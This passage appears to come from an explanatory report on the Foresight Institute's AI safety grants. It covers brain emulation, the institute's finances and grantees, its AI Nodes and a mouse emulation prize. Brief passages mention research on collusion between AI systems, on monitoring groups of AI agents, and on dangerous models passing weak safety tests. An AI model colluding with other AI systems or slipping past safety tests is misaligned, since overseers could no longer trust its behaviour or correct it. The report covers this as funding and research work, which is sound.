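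Recording is further behind. Since 2008 the amount of neural data that instruments can capture has grown about a hundredfold, yet no method can record every electrical pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording to remain limited in large brains for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. Researchers also don't know which details an emulation has to include. For example, models still mostly leave out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. Computers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons, so computing power alone won't solve these problems.

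Supporters of the approach reply that AI will speed up the work. Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI workshop*, written before the event, argued that progress in AI had made neurotechnology more urgent as a defense and had also opened new routes to it. The claim that AI can help has support, since AI programs that trace neurons through microscope images are one reason the cost of mapping fell so far. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a modest grant may make more difference there than in a crowded field. Emulation also faces different obstacles from machine learning, which makes it a reasonable hedge in case progress toward AGI stalls.

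But faster neuroscience would change whether emulation or AGI arrives first only if AI sped up emulation more than AGI development, and there is no good evidence that it does. The workshop announcement listed insights into building "more human-like AGI" among the possible benefits. Such insights could bring AGI forward and leave less time to develop emulation first.

Foresight's other answer is a less detailed, "lo-fi" emulation that would copy behavior without copying the whole brain. One example in the original call was to film a laboratory mouse throughout its life and train a model on the video, with no brain data. In its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, Foresight prefers such methods to "costly long-term research".

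This might well be fast enough, but it gives up much of what made emulation attractive. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes of behavior inside the brain, and call a model that only matches the behavior a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

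A lo-fi copy of a person would also be least trustworthy in situations unlike its training data, which are where a powerful AI most needs human values. Foresight is aware of this problem and has asked for projects that better predict behavior in unfamiliar conditions. Brain data may still help make ordinary AI safer or easier to understand. But as a way to have human minds running on computers before AGI, the full version of the strategy looks too slow and the lo-fi version looks too weak.

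The neurotechnology projects Foresight has funded include a simulation of how a brain grows from a single cell, AI designs based on small circuits that recur in the brain, and a method for mapping brains with light instead of electron microscopes. Foresight describes the mapping method as dramatically cheaper and faster but gives no figures. None of these descriptions points to a published finding, so the best-documented work by Foresight's grantees in this area is still a report funded by someone else.

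### The growth in income

Foresight grew quickly in these years. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tax returns collected by ProPublica.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 2020 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 2021 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| 2022 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| 2023 | 3.56 | 2.62 | 3.02 |
| 2024 | 9.36 | 3.75 | 8.89 |

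The jump in 2024 is partly due to a single gift. According to the fuller copy of the 2024 return on Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes non-profits' filings, someone gave Foresight an asset worth $4,486,088, nearly half of that year's revenue. Without it, revenue would have been $4.87 million, still 37% more than in 2023. The return names neither the donor nor the asset. Cryptocurrency is a plausible guess, because Foresight accepts it and reported the gift separately from publicly traded shares. Foresight sold $4.76 million of assets other than securities that year, so it probably turned at least part of the gift into cash.

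Foresight left much of the new money unspent. Its endowment received $2.42 million in 2024, and by the end of the year donors had placed conditions on $4.21 million of Foresight's net assets, up from $0.41 million a year earlier. Duettmann's pay had roughly tripled since 2020, to $276,150.

The best-documented funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its website confirms two grants from 2023. *Foresight Institute* (2023), published in July, records $1 million for the Existential Hope program. A second page with the same title, published in October, records $290,000 for Existential Hope and the technology trees. Neither grant was for the AI safety program, although the donor's interest in AI makes that easy to assume.

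The Future of Life Institute has continued to support the same side of Foresight's work. Its *Foresight Institute* (2026) records another $485,000 for Existential Hope, and Grantable, a website that collects grant data, lists an undated $247,000 grant for a course on worldbuilding.

### Who received the grants

Grants grew from 6% of Foresight's spending in 2022 to 39% in 2024. Foresight paid $109,058 in grants in 2022, according to the tax return summarized by Intellispect, a website on non-profit finances, and $1,468,345 in 2024. Both totals cover all of its fields, from longevity to space. Intellispect also lists $436,500 for the AI Objectives Institute, but grants to US organizations on the 2022 return can total no more than $35,063, so this payment probably belongs to another year.

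The Civic Intelligence copy of the 2024 return lists the US organizations that received grants. The largest sum, $145,419, went to Empiriqal, a non-profit registered in Delaware. FAR AI, which does AI safety research, received $107,110, the University of Pennsylvania $100,000 and Midfield Security $90,000. Convergence Analysis, which studies scenarios for advanced AI, received $77,116, and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, received $70,000. Ashgro received $59,200, and Neurotrust and the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies received $50,000 each. Foresight also gave $20,000 to the Open Collective Foundation and $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, both for general purposes.

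The return gives the purpose of most payments only as "research grant", so it is hard to say how much of this was for AI safety. FAR AI works in the field, and Convergence Analysis, MATS, the consciousness institute and Neurotrust appear on Foresight's list of AI safety grantees. These five received about $354,000 in total. Another $596,000 went to recipients abroad, whom the return doesn't name, and $93,500 went to individuals in the United States. Some of the foreign money was probably for AI safety, since Foresight's list includes people at ETH Zurich, Oxford and Cambridge. If all the foreign and individual grants were for AI safety, the total would be about $1.04 million, near the bottom of the range Foresight had announced. Any AI work at Empiriqal, Midfield Security, Ashgro or Pennsylvania would add to it. Foresight therefore plausibly kept its promise of $1 million a year in 2024,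 but the return isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

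## Larger grants, the AI Nodes and the change of leadership, 2025–2026

In January 2025 Foresight announced that its AI safety grants would total $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. This was about three times the budget it had given a few months earlier and more than the whole institute had spent in 2024. According to Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025), past grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and applicants could ask for whatever they thought their project needed.

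### The 2025 calls

The money was for automating research and forecasting, security, multi-agent safety and neurotechnology. Foresight would not consider general alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and noted that many other funders already focused on it. It later published lists of the specific projects it wanted. Foresight warned in its guidelines for applicants, *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), that proposals outside those lists would face a far higher standard.

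Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on research and forecasting included a request for "past-casting", in which a developer trains a forecasting model only on material from before a certain date, say 2015, and has it predict the following ten years. Because the outcomes are already known, the developer can score a ten-year forecast immediately.

In security, Foresight wanted automated red-teaming, in which an AI system attacks software to find its weak points. For multi-agent safety, it asked for AI agents that find deals from which everyone involved would gain, then negotiate and enforce them. This idea comes directly from *Gaming the Future*. The neurotechnology call included "brain-aligned" models, which developers would adjust using recordings of people's brain activity and behavior, hoping to make the models act in safer and more human ways.

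Reviewers judged each project on five criteria: how much it could reduce existential risk from AI, whether it could make real progress before AGI arrived, how well it fit the four areas, whether the team could do the work, and how much a risky idea would achieve if it succeeded. Foresight preferred projects with concrete results in one to three years. This preference is hard to reconcile with an interest in speculative work, and it counts heavily against full brain emulation, which is probably decades away.

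Grantees had to report twice a year on how they used the money and what they achieved, so Foresight should have a fairly good record of what the grants produced. It has published little of that record.

It is also unclear how much Foresight paid. In June 2026 the latest tax return on its *About* page was for 2024, and no return for 2025 appears to be public. In 2024 Foresight paid about $1.5 million in grants across all its fields, so keeping the new promise would have meant paying more than three times that amount for AI safety alone. Its reserves could have covered this for a year, though donors had placed conditions on nearly half of them.

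But the program slowed partway through the year. Foresight Institute told applicants that it was shifting the focus of the grants, would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round, and might take longer than usual to make decisions. Unless the earlier rounds were unusually large, the total for 2025 was probably below $4.5 million. The tax return should show the approximate total.

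### The AI Nodes

Foresight explained the shift in November 2025 in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. The AI Nodes are shared workplaces for people who use AI in science or work on AI safety, and Foresight planned to open both on April 1, 2026. Most grants would now go to people who wanted to work there.

A project at a Node can get a grant, office space and computing power. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, researchers who don't want a grant can apply for just a free desk or free computing. Foresight makes "funding-only" grants only in exceptional cases. It expects grantees to attend one of its workshops in Berlin or the Bay Area, with travel paid.

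By mid-2026 the budget was about $3 million a year, with typical grants of $10,000 to $100,000. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists seven fields:

- security
- private AI, which includes ways to process sensitive data without exposing it
- decentralized and cooperative AI
- tools for science and forecasting
- neurotechnology
- longevity
- molecular nanotechnology

In every field, Foresight gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool.

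The announced total fell by about two fifths, and it now also had to cover longevity and nanotechnology. Foresight waived the AI safety criteria for those two fields but planned smaller grants there. The funders included private donors, Protocol Labs, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital sits on Foresight's board.

Foresight revised the terms again for a call that closed on October 31, 2026. Typical grants were now $30,000 to $100,000, and grantees had to publish their code, data and results openly, which Foresight had previously only preferred. By then the network had a third site, in Cape Town, run with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight names six people who appear to be the first Node grantees, but gives no grant amounts or results.

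### Why spread AI work over many places?

Foresight argues that researchers who rent their computers depend on whoever owns them. According to its *I. Local Compute*, five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. A researcher who rents from them may expose private data, face sudden price increases or lose access. Foresight's *II. Coordination and accountability* gives an example from 2026, when the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on two AI models and researchers lost access overnight with little explanation.

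Foresight also makes a political argument that if people come to need AI to work and pursue their goals, those who control the computers will control what everyone else can do. It therefore wants ordinary people to own some of the hardware. One project it asked for is a small cluster of computers that a non-expert could set up at home and that might pay for itself by selling its idle time.

The practical argument is good. A research group that runs an openly available model on its own machines can keep its data private, and nobody else can switch the model off. But outsiders still need the makers' permission to study the strongest closed models. The political argument holds only at a much larger scale. A few dozen grants won't noticeably change the share held by five companies, which is presumably why Foresight asked applicants for a business plan as well as a prototype.

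In the autumn call, Foresight also sought ways to keep AI systems in check without a central authority. In one approach, which Foresight takes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, agents agree on boundaries that none will cross, instead of trying to combine everyone's preferences into one goal. Each party then keeps something the others can't take, even if negotiations fail. This approach resembles the rule of voluntary dealings in *Gaming the Future* and has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide where the boundaries are and what happens to an agent that crosses one.

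### The Berlin workshop and the mouse prize

The Foresight Institute invited about 80 researchers, engineers and funders to its Secure and Sovereign AI Workshop in Berlin in 2026. They worked on AI for computer security, private computing and cooperation among many AI systems. The institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* describes a $10,000 prize for the project with the most votes from participants, but doesn't name a winner.

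Duettmann gave a talk called "Sovereign Compute Starts at Home". Pascal Berrang spoke about using zero-knowledge proofs to check the safety of AI systems. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to prove that its model had passed a certain test without revealing the model. The proof's usefulness would depend on the quality of the test, since a dangerous model can pass a poor one.

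The Lo-Fi Mouse Emulation Prize grew from the 2023 idea of training a model on video of a mouse's whole life. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* lists the writer Gwern and the AI researcher Jacob Cannell among those interested in the plan at a workshop that year.

The prize has three stages. In the first, described in Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Emulation Prize Stage 1 Data Collection*, researchers propose ways to record both the behavior and the brain activity of mice acting naturally and unpredictably. In the later stages, entrants submit models whose main task is to predict what a mouse will do next. Foresight planned to publish some of the data for entrants or keep it to test their models.

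This is a better experiment than the original proposal to use video alone, because it tests whether the brain recordings contain useful information that the video does not. If adding them doesn't help the same model predict behavior more accurately, the case for collecting expensive brain data becomes weaker, at least for this purpose. Even good predictions in one enclosure wouldn't show that the model had copied the mouse's mind. Foresight does not appear to have announced any winners.

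Foresight also said in November 2025 that it had funded the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but the Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the report. The two may have shared the cost, or Foresight may have been counting its grants to two of the authors. If Foresight did pay for part of it, the report is the clearest published result of its spending on neurotechnology.

### Could the program speed up dangerous AI?

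Computing power and tools for automating research are as useful for building more powerful AI as they are for making AI safe. Foresight could therefore hasten the dangers it wants to prevent.

Foresight Institute answers this mainly through the projects it chooses. It says it is particularly interested in automating work such as testing models and understanding how they work, and it favors applicants who have a plan to prevent misuse. It also wants the tools to be open source, so that a few companies don't control them. On computing, it concedes that open access "can be dangerous in some ways" but argues that centralization has risks too.

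The projects it had funded by 2025 mostly support this reply. They included an assistant for human forecasters, a test of whether debate between AI agents improves their predictions, and a way of using language models to judge whether scientific findings will hold up. None of these would speed up AGI development much. The leading AI companies also have far more computing power than Foresight can give away and build their own research tools, so an open tool probably helps outsiders more than it helps the companies.

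But some outsiders are dangerous. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson had themselves warned in 2017 that some people would release AGI without restraint, and those people could use open tools too. Once a tool is public, nobody can take it back. The requirement to publish everything makes this worse, because it rules out the obvious precaution of giving a program that finds security flaws to defenders first. Centralization is risky, but that doesn't mean more open computing makes the world safer overall. To show that it does, Foresight would have to compare the two risks, which it has not done in any detail.

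At the current scale, the direct effect on the speed of AI development is probably tiny. The risk would be larger if the work succeeded and home clusters or open research assistants spread widely.

### Are the areas still underexplored?

Foresight's view that other funders had neglected its areas was reasonable in 2023, but it is now out of date for at least two of those areas.

The clearest change is in multi-agent safety. On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a fund of up to $10 million (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. The fund supports research on how AI agents from many organizations interact, including how groups of agents fail and how people can monitor them.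 According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a single project can receive up to $1 million over one or two years, ten times the top of Foresight's usual range. Someone from the Cooperative AI Foundation had earlier received a Foresight grant, but there is no evidence that this led to the fund.

Foresight still has a role in some areas that the new fund excludes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists AI that helps people negotiate with one another, which Foresight had asked for in 2025, and the concentration of power, which is the main reason for the Nodes. The fund also rejects simple models that don't involve realistic AI agents, so it would probably have turned down Keenan Pepper's mathematical playgrounds. However, researchers studying collusion between AI systems can now apply to a much richer funder.

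The number of software flaws found with AI surged in 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026), a call for work on cyber defense, gives two examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it.

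These discoveries support Foresight's long-standing view that important software needs mathematical proof as well as careful programming. They also make one of its 2025 requests less useful, because a small grant for another flaw-finding tool adds little when a general-purpose AI model can find so many flaws. Repairing old software and proving new software correct now look like better uses of the money, although ARIA also funds work in this area.

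Forecasting is also less neglected than it was. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, ran its own call for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning (*Request for proposals*). In its general 2025 call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, about eight times what Foresight had announced for a year.

Neurotechnology is the remaining area where Foresight's money may matter, since few people work on brain emulation. But so few may work on it because it is unpromising, and doubts remain about whether emulation can arrive in time.

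Foresight seems to have noticed that the field had filled up. Its autumn 2026 call moved toward home computing and insurance against damage caused by AI. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect AI companies and charge careless ones more. Foresight acknowledges the main difficulty, that the worst accidents would cost more than any insurer could pay. Economists and lawyers have written about the idea for years, but Foresight had not seen anyone really put it into practice, so insurance is a more convincing gap than multi-agent safety now is.

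### Duettmann's departure

Duettmann stepped down as president and CEO in October 2026, and Foresight Institute now lists her as a board member. Earlier that year, she opened and closed the institute's first festival in London, which was planned for June.

Foresight does not appear to have published a reason for the change or the name of a successor. Wikipedia still listed Duettmann as CEO in late November. Karolina Eklöw was chief operating officer in June 2026. The person in that post filled in as president in 2016, but nothing public shows that Eklöw has done the same.

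The autumn call for proposals closed in the month Duettmann left. Foresight expected to take about three months to review the applications, so the first decisions under the new terms are due around the end of January 2027.
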